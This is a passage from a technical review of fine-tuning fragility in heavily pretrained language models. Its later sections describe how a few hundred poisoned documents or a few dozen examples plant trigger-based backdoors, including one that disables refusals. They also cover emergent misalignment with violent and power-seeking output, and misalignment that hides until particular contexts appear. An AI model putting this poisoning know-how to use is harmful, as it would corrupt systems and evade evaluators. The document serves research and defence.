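Sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights slightly uphill, to where the loss is higher, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a sharp valley, even a small move uphill produces a steep gradient, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Each step needs two gradient calculations, so training takes about twice as much computation.

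Watts and colleagues greatly reduced the damage from fine-tuning on code by pretraining with SAM. The method might have worked only by slowing learning, so that the model never reached the fragile stage. To check, they compared models with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, ordinary models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the range tested. Low loss and long pretraining therefore don't make a model fragile unless training also leads it to a sharp region of the loss landscape.

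The curvature measurements support this reading. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, and its reduction in damage did not come from smaller weight changes. That curvature still rose with more pretraining tokens, but more slowly than in ordinary models.

The same study also varied the learning rate in 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. Higher peak rates consistently improved the trade-off between learning code and keeping old abilities, even at ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Shorter decay phases also helped. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest phase tested, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning.

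Because the decay phase matters so much, Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only during that phase, which preserved much of the benefit. They also applied it during a final 50 billion tokens of mid-training to OLMo-2-1B, a model that had already had ordinary pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. Compared with ordinary mid-training, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and by 35% after instruction tuning, but it did not help after fine-tuning on music.

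Four-bit quantization lowered the ordinary model's average score from 43.2 to 38.9 and the SAM model's from 42.9 to 40.6. About 80% of the SAM model's resulting lead comes from one test, school mathematics, on which the ordinary model dropped from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. The two quantized models were nearly level on the other nine tests.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

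new weight = old weight − gradient step − learning rate × λ × old weight

Most developers set λ to 0.1, but in the overtrained model described earlier, 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. For all four, λ = 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. That value also gave the lowest base-model loss for the largest model, while the three smaller models had their lowest loss at 0.5 or 0.6.

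This supports the general claim that the recipe matters, but it is weak evidence about sharpness. The study measured how well models learned new tasks, not how much they forgot. It explains its results through other effects of stronger weight decay, which made the topic and sentiment of a text easier to read from the hidden states, simplified the matrices that direct the model's attention, and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did find a link to fragility. Among models with similar loss, those trained with stronger weight decay degraded less when quantized, though the learning rate had a larger effect.

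### Changing the route into fine-tuning

Patil and colleagues tested a gradual switch from pretraining loss to fine-tuning loss. The method starts from the same base model, so in the expansion above, H stays the same and only Δ changes. It worked on the late OLMo-1B checkpoints, which shows that sharpness at the start of fine-tuning doesn't by itself determine the amount of damage. The result doesn't establish whether the number of pretraining tokens or learning-rate decay made those checkpoints sensitive.

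An experiment with an image classifier distinguishes between two possible reasons the method works. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on other kinds of images, such as sketches and paintings. The first column of results shows how well it still classified ImageNet photographs.

| Use of ImageNet data during further training | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on the new pictures |
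|---|---|---|
| None (abrupt switch) | 14.0% | 75.9% |
| Fixed share for the first quarter | 79.0% | 76.1% |
| Falling share over the first quarter | 78.8% | 76.2% |
| Falling share throughout | 83.9% | 76.4% |

Over the first quarter, a fixed share of old data protected the old ability as well as a falling share did. Most of the protection therefore came from including old data, and gradually reducing its share added little.

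Gentler early steps may also contribute. Rofin and colleagues found that hidden states drift fastest at the start of fine-tuning. Patil and colleagues ran experiments on small networks. When each new task scrambled the image pixels in a different way, starting at a low learning rate worked about as well as the gradual switch, but it hardly helped when each task shuffled the labels instead. A team that downloads a finished model cannot change its pretraining, but it can control these early steps. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task.

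### Showing the model later data early

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied three stages of training instead of two. In their main example, they pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained it on music data and then on chemistry, and measured how much of the music it retained. For some models, pretraining also included part of the music data or one full pass over it. A full pass was 30 to 300 million tokens, at most about 3% of the pretraining total.

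After training on music until improvement stopped, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, those exposed to the music earlier had forgotten less of it. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between old and new abilities in three other sequences, which included instruction data, and in models with one billion parameters. Two models can therefore look equally good after one round of fine-tuning but forget different amounts during the next.

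A stricter version of the experiment used each music token only once, either in pretraining or in the music stage. Moving music tokens into pretraining made the model worse at music at first, but better at music after it was trained on chemistry. The specialised pretraining described earlier also mixes domain data into pretraining, though its aim is to lower the loss on the domain itself.

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit of early exposure with a two-layer linear network. Without early exposure, the network can learn the music task only by altering features that it also uses for general text, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes. With early exposure, it learns separate features for music, which later training doesn't change. A small amount of music data is enough because a feature of strength β in that data has an effective strength of αβ when music makes up a share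 α of pretraining. With β = 10 and α = 0.03, the effective strength is 0.3, and the network learns the feature if 0.3 is above the threshold for learning it.

The study identifies another way the recipe affects fragility, but it provides little evidence about the learning-rate account. Its explanation does not involve sharpness, it did not vary the length of pretraining, and its smaller models were trained on only about 74 tokens per parameter.

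### Costs and scale of the evidence

Most of these remedies trade some quality in the base model, or some computation, for a better model later.

| Remedy | Largest model tested | Effect on the base model | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning-rate decay | 8 billion parameters (1 billion with 2 trillion tokens) | Loss higher by 0.05 to 0.13, test average lower by 0.1 to 2.1 points | None |
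| Stronger weight decay | 4 billion (1 billion at 140 tokens per parameter) | Loss higher by 0.012 at 140 tokens per parameter | None |
| SAM throughout pretraining | 150 million | Similar or slightly higher loss | About twice the computation |
| SAM in the final stage only | 1 billion | Test average lower by 0.3 points | Twice the computation during that stage |
| Gradual change of loss | 1 billion | None | Needs pretraining text and extra computation early in fine-tuning |
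| Early exposure | 1 billion | No worse on general text after all three stages | Developer must have the later data before pretraining |

Of these remedies, only removing learning-rate decay has been tested at eight billion parameters, and that test did not use trillions of tokens. The evidence for higher peak learning rates and shorter decay phases in fine-tuning comes from models with 60 million parameters. No one knows whether any of these remedies would help a frontier model. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large or heavily overtrained models, a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than the extra plasticity.

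### When every run ends at a learning rate of zero

The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues are the hardest results to explain by learning rate. All of the runs ended at a learning rate of zero, yet models trained on more tokens were still more fragile, so decay alone cannot be the cause.

Watts and colleagues changed the recipe along with the amount of data in their similar runs, so those runs can't separate the two effects. They tuned the peak learning rate for each token budget to get the best base model. For models with 60 million parameters, the chosen rate fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. Their experiments show that a lower peak rate makes a model sharper, so some of the added fragility in the longer runs may come from the lower rate rather than the extra data.

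A broader version of the account could cover the runs whose learning rate ends at zero. Springer and colleagues' longest runs had 32 times as many tokens as the shortest. If the same schedule is stretched to fit, the model spends 32 times as many steps below any given learning rate. A low rate permits greater sharpness, but the model may need many steps to reach that sharpness. That would fit the benefit of short decay phases and the failure of the brief decay experiment on SmolLM3. More tokens would then do harm partly by prolonging the time at low rates. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the number of tokens while holding the length of the decay phase fixed.

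The amount of data could also affect fragility independently of the training recipe. In the linear network that Springer and colleagues analysed, every new feature adds a weak point whatever the learning-rate schedule. Consistent with this, the 70-million-parameter model grew more fragile under warmup-stable-decay. The 160-million-parameter model did not, but it was trained on at most 625 tokens per parameter, while some models in the controlled runs were trained on more than 4,000. Very small models trained for very long may therefore become fragile for reasons that did not yet affect the larger model.

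SmolLM3 is the best evidence against the idea that more pretraining tokens alone make a model fragile. The three-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. Neither the drift caused by fine-tuning nor the damage from quantization grew much until the learning rate fell. Together with the controlled runs, this suggests that long pretraining does little harm while the learning rate is high but may add to the damage once the rate falls. A direct test would take early and late checkpoints from SmolLM3's constant phase, lower the learning rate over equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tune the resulting models on the same data.

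## How a small share of bad fine-tuning examples can change a pretrained model

Bad examples can still change a heavily pretrained model when more good ones barely do, because training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. The model already gives good answers a high probability, so training on more of them barely changes its weights. Bad answers usually start with a low probability, so training on them changes the weights much more.

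### One bad example against 49 good ones

A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When it trains on an example whose answer has probability p, the gradient raises that answer's score with a strength of

pull = 1 − p

In a simplified case where each answer is a single token, a model might give good answers a probability of 0.98 and a bad answer a probability of 0.01. Each good example would then pull on the model with a strength of 0.02, and the bad one with 0.99. In a set of 49 good examples and one bad one, the good examples have a combined pull of 0.98, which the bad example roughly balances.

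The share of bad examples needed to offset the good ones falls as the model improves. If a weaker model gave good answers a probability of only 0.80, each good example would pull with a strength of 0.20, and about one example in six would have to be bad to balance the rest. Better pretraining weakens the pull of good examples, which could make a model both hard to improve and easy to harm.

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that good and bad examples push the same weights in opposite directions. It also assumes an early stage of fine-tuning, because the imbalance fades as the model learns. Once the bad answer's probability reaches 0.5, its pull has fallen to 0.5, and any good answer that has lost probability pulls harder than before.

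When good and bad examples answer the same question, a small share of bad ones does little damage. On average, training changes an answer's score in proportion to the answer's share of the examples minus its current probability, so training settles when the two are equal. With one bad example in 50, the model learns to give the bad answer 2% of the time. A small share does serious harm only if the bad examples teach something that the good ones do not contradict. For example, a thousand ordinary recipes give a model no reason to refuse a dangerous request, so they hardly counteract an example that teaches it to comply. In that case, the damage should depend on the number of bad examples rather than their share.

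Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, proved a formal version of this argument for pretraining. At the weights that minimise the loss on clean data, the clean examples have no net pull. If a small share ε of the data turns bad, only the bad data pulls at first, and the weights move until the clean data holds them back. In a single direction with curvature h, where the bad data pulls with strength g, the result is

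shift in the weights = ε × g / h

rise in clean loss = ½ × ε² × g² / h

Bad data at a share of 1% would therefore do a hundredth of the damage of bad data at 10%. High curvature reduces the damage here, because training runs until the weights settle and a steep valley keeps them close to where they were. The earlier formula, in which high curvature increased the damage, applies when fine-tuning moves the weights a fixed distance.

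Actual pretraining runs did not follow the square law. When Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the pretraining data at random, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text grew roughly as ε^a, where a was not a whole number. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in language data and to training that stops before the weights settle. Their explanation implies an exponent below 2, which would make small amounts of corruption more harmful, relative to large ones, than under the square law.

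### Why the number can matter more than the share

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they should do little to counteract the bad ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

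The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

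success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. These numbers are rough, since Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, which took more poisoned examples. In a test where the trigger switched the answers from English to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

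Suppose the 100 bad examples in the team's set of 10,000 all teach the same triggered behaviour. They make up only 1% of the data, but fewer than 100 were enough in these experiments. Filtering would have to be very thorough to help, because a filter that caught 90% of 1,000 poisoned examples would still leave 100.

Taking a small random sample could protect the team better than selecting the examples with the highest loss. If a pool of a million examples contains 100 poisoned ones, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average. Selecting by highest loss might pick most of the 100, because it favors answers to which the base model assigns low probability.

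The learning rate also matters, as expected if each bad example changes the weights in proportion to it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A low learning rate during fine-tuning, which Rofin and colleagues recommend for preventing forgetting, would therefore also give some protection against poisoning.

One result does not fit the gradient example. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, Llama needed more of them to learn the backdoor after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. If clean training only made the model better at good answers, it should not have made the poisoned examples less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean examples moved the weights to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn, but they have no firm explanation.

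Clean data can also remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning a poisoned Llama model on enough clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples that directly corrected the unwanted behaviour reduced the rate to below 30%. A few good examples can therefore also change a model a great deal if they address something it gets wrong.

### Bad behaviour without a trigger

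Most accidental contamination has no trigger. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested two cases without a trigger and one with a trigger, called a backdoor, on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were bad. In the first case without a trigger, the bad examples were helpful replies to harmful requests, and in the second they were politically one-sided answers about Joe Biden. In both cases, the rest of the training set was harmless text from books. The backdoor examples taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

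The researchers scored each model's harmful or biased behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during five passes over the data. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. If the regression used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 to the rise for harmful replies and about 0.09 for political bias. Larger models also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13).

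OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also vulnerable. They reached nearly the highest possible score for political bias after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were one-sided. The book passages didn't train them to answer political questions fairly, so this again looks like a case in which the good data does little to counteract the bad.

Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception: its larger versions were less susceptible than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The smallest Gemma 2 model was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the pattern may reflect its unusual weakness rather than any unusual resistance in the larger versions.

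Two smaller experiments fit the general trend. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on data with 100 poisoned examples. The three-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many of the targeted texts as the smallest model, while accuracy on normal test questions did not change. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. With 1% of the examples poisoned, a one-billion-parameter model became markedly more toxic in response to prompts in that dialect but hardly changed in response to prompts in standard English. They report a stronger effect in a model three times as large.

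Larger models may learn bad behaviour faster simply because they generally need fewer examples to learn anything. Bowen and colleagues propose checking whether size has a stronger effect on harmful behaviour than on harmless behaviour. Until someone does, these results show that large models are easy to change, but not that they are easy to harm and hard to improve.

### Corrupted answers

Ordinary errors in a dataset include garbled text and answers attached to the wrong question. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to four billion parameters on about 11,000 instruction examples. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers in one of four ways. The table gives approximate averages at 25% corruption. The second column shows how often the models' answers followed the corrupted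 pattern. For reversed text, the researchers restored the answers to normal order before checking their accuracy.

| Corruption of 25% of the answers | Answers that follow the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in reverse order | nearly 100% | near 0% |
| Words in reverse order | nearly 100% | 45% |
| Answers that contradict the request or the facts | 70% | 25% |
| Answers to a different question | low | 80% |

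The last row fits the idea that bad examples do the most damage when they all change the model in the same way. Reversed answers all teach one simple rule. Randomly mismatched answers share only their irrelevance, so their effects largely cancel out, and they had little effect on the models until nearly all the data was corrupted.

The first two rows are harder to explain because the gradient example does not predict them. A model that merely matched its training data would reverse about a quarter of its answers, but these models reversed almost all of them.

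Larger models were better at learning to contradict the facts. Phi-4-mini had the highest accuracy before the experiment, 97%, and lost the most. With reversed words, the effect of size varied between model families. At the lowest dose, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were damaged less, with accuracy rising from 20% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest.

The smallest number of corrupted examples tested in this study was about 2,800, so the study gives no evidence about small shares of bad examples. Scaria and colleagues also compared their models with the developers' instruction-tuned versions, not with models fine-tuned on the clean dataset, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself.

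### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model learns from bad examples of one narrow kind. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then included violent and power-seeking statements.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. ("Overtrained" here means fine-tuned for too long, not pretrained on many tokens.) They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentences, and a judge model scored the completions. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

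GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs. They were the only open models above 200 billion parameters that their developers had already trained as assistants. Three others became misaligned in one run. Larger models tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.67, which rose to 0.90 when the researchers fine-tuned on medical data. But the size at which the effect appears depends on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical fine-tuning.

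Models that behaved better at the start also deteriorated more. This is consistent with the gradient example, because a well-behaved model gives bad answers a lower probability, so training on them produces larger gradients. But a model that starts with a high score also has more room to decline, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

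The timing is harder to reconcile with the gradient example, which predicts the largest change at the start of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after eight of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, without any detectable misalignment. Its broader behaviour deteriorated only later. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

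These runs used only insecure code, so they do not show what share of a mixed dataset would be enough to have the same effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested mixtures of insecure code and harmless data and concluded that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until particular contexts trigger it. A model trained on such a mixture could therefore pass a general test and still misbehave in those contexts.

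Some of the effect may not require bad examples. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another study had reported 4.0% after training on misaligned code. The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that an abrupt change of data can cause some of the harm that researchers attribute to the content of bad examples.

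### How pretraining can protect a model

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining made classifiers more robust to wrong labels. They compared pretrained classifiers with ones that had no pretraining, so the result does not show what happens as pretraining gets very long. Scattered wrong labels are also a mild kind of contamination, because correct labels on similar examples contradict them.

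Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that pretraining makes a model resist fine-tuning of any kind. In their experiments, further fine-tuning quickly moved aligned models back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. The researchers call this tendency elasticity and found that it grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing all its training data at once. Because its capacity is limited, it favours the larger dataset. When a small new dataset arrives, the model gets worse at predicting the older ones, in inverse proportion to their size:

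loss of fit to the fine-tuning data / loss of fit to the pretraining data ≈ size of the pretraining data / size of the fine-tuning data

Llama-3-8B was pretrained on about four million times as many tokens as 10,000 instruction examples contain. The theory implies that the model would lose what it learned from those examples roughly four million times as fast as what it learned in pretraining, up to a constant factor. This figure is an extreme case because the theory assumes the model trains on all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, which gives the fine-tuning data more influence than its size suggests.

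Elasticity can pull a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, which may remove a harmful habit it picked up in fine-tuning but may equally remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. A few bad examples could then undo safety training because they push the model in a direction it already tends to go. This would explain why so little data is needed, without assuming that bad examples are generally more powerful than good ones.

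In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a harmful influence survives later training. They pretrained five models on web text that included claims favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data. The table shows how many percentage points the claims added to the model's preference for the favoured company when they made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

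| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models absorbed about as much of the bias but kept less of it. The test used only 20 held-out pairs of statements for each pair of companies, so the order of the two largest models means little, but the overall decline is clear. Because all five models went through the same fine-tuning, the most likely explanation is that the larger ones learned more from the clean examples. This agrees with Bowen and colleagues, who found that larger models learned more from bad examples. Backdoors may behave differently, since Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more likely to keep them through safety training.

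The contents of the pretraining data can matter more than any of this. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that might teach a model about biological threats, then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The models scored low on questions about the removed subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

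The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on text about the subject. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, about 85 times as much text as in 10,000 typical instruction examples. Safeguards added after ordinary pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

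This suggests why a small number of examples is so effective in other experiments. Thirty conversations improved LIMA's chat replies because the base model could already converse, and a few dozen harmful replies may likewise bring out something the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning takes far more data when it has to supply missing knowledge. Filtering may protect less against changes that require no special knowledge, such as a biased tone or a willingness to comply.

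### Model size and length of pretraining

Most of the evidence that stronger models are easier to harm comes from comparing models of different sizes, rather than models pretrained for different lengths of time. Bowen and colleagues compared models within families, whose members often train on similar amounts of text. The largest Llama 3 model, for example, had far fewer training tokens per parameter than the smallest. If larger models in such a family are more vulnerable, overtraining cannot be the reason.

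Graf and colleagues pretrained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models also got more pretraining. The largest model was trained on 20 times as many tokens as the smallest and, at any given share of poisoned data, 20 times as many poisoned tokens. This matters most at the lowest dose, 0.001% of tokens, where the effect after pretraining rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger number of poisoned tokens could explain that increase as easily as the larger model size.

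Souly and colleagues varied the length of pretraining separately. They took three checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each on the same poisoned batches at the same learning rate. Within four batches, all three learned to switch from English to German after the trigger, and the amount of earlier pretraining made no visible difference. In their main experiment, halving or doubling the clean text for the two smallest models also made little difference.

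These tests would probably have missed an effect that appears only in heavily overtrained models. The last Pythia checkpoint was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 43 per parameter, while OLMo-1B's results after fine-tuning began to fall at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. The dose was also large enough to hide a modest difference in sensitivity, since four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,100 poisoned samples.

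Two other studies found that pretraining length matters, but neither measured how easily a finished model picks up bad behaviour from a few fine-tuning examples. Ji and colleagues found that longer pretraining increases elasticity, meaning that the model loses what it learned in fine-tuning more quickly. Halder and colleagues studied a 774-million-parameter model with corrupted text in its pretraining data, and found that both the size of the damage and how it depended on the dose of corrupted text changed during pretraining.

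Progressive sensitivity is a reason to expect an effect in fine-tuning as well, because bad examples that pull strongly on the weights can change them a lot. But Springer and colleagues measured the loss of general abilities, which can happen even when the fine-tuning data is good. After long pretraining, a model might lose some of its general knowledge more easily without learning harmful behavior any faster.

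## How leaked test questions distort the evidence

Test-set contamination can make the choice of fine-tuning data look unimportant in two ways. First, it can raise the starting score, as described earlier, which leaves little room for better data to improve it. Second, the model may have memorised answers that it does not yet give reliably. Almost any further training can then bring them out, so good and bad data seem to work equally well.

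Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the test questions and can solve a share a of the rest. Its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × a

If the model has memorised the answers to half the test questions (m = 0.5), curated data that raises its accuracy on the rest (a) from 40% to 50% raises the score only from 70% to 75%, which hides half of the improvement. Memorisation is harder to notice when the model does not yet give the memorised answers, because the score does not stay flat. If the model only needs to learn the expected answer format to produce them, any dataset that teaches the format raises the score a lot.

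### Random rewards on Qwen models

The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each mathematics problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

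In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with worse rewards in place of the correct ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows how many percentage points it gained.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 | 10.2 |
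| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On MATH-500, rewarding Qwen's answers by coin toss raised its score almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, however, usually gained little from wrong or random rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

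Shao and colleagues proposed that training had strengthened a useful habit from pretraining, which was writing Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. After training on random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. Simply making it begin with a sentence about using Python raised its MATH-500 score to 64.4%. But code cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding only wrong answers that contained no code worked as well on MATH-500 as the original reward for wrong answers.

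Random rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero, so it is less obvious why they would strengthen any habit. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping limits decreases in that token's probability but not increases. Random rewards therefore tend to favour what the model already does often.

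### Leaked problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the model was recalling leaked answers. They gave several models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
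| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (an American competition) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given the same incomplete problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 but only 2.0% of LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that the model had seen the older problems, often with their solutions.

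Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten calculation steps to test whether the leak explained the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

Unlike the problems in MATH-500, the new ones are long calculations with decimal answers. A model rarely gets these exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. The correct reward therefore carried more information than the usual 1 or 0. The experiment shows that random rewards do not help with every kind of mathematics, but it does not fully separate the effect of leaked answers from that of useful habits. Clipping could also strengthen both, since Wu and colleagues use it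 to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 without the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Reinforcement learning with the template largely brought its score back up to that level, so some of the gain only made up for the drop the template had caused.

These findings also bear on the claim that a few hundred good examples are enough for difficult mathematics. Ye and colleagues trained a larger Qwen2.5 model on LIMO and tested it on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, so recall may have contributed to its high scores. Recall cannot fully explain the results, because the choice of data still made a large difference. Training the same model on NuminaMath lowered its MATH-500 score by 20 points.

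### What later work concluded

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on rewards for wrong answers, it became more certain of the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of problems and solutions. Llama and OLMo became less certain of the correct answers and worse at predicting the full text. The researchers could raise or lower Qwen's scores on leaked tests by strengthening or weakening certain units in its middle layers. However, they treated every question whose answer changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

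In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as the main cause of the gains from random rewards. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. But they note that the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 both show contamination on MATH-500, so this result does not rule out recall.

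They argue instead that strong models suffer less from random rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

n × (G − n) / G

In a group of 16 answers, this loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. In both cases, though, it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given. The formula helps explain why strong models remain stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

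Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that random rewards can work without leaked questions. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated school mathematics problems, using either correct or random rewards.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
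| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion tokens of mid-training | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

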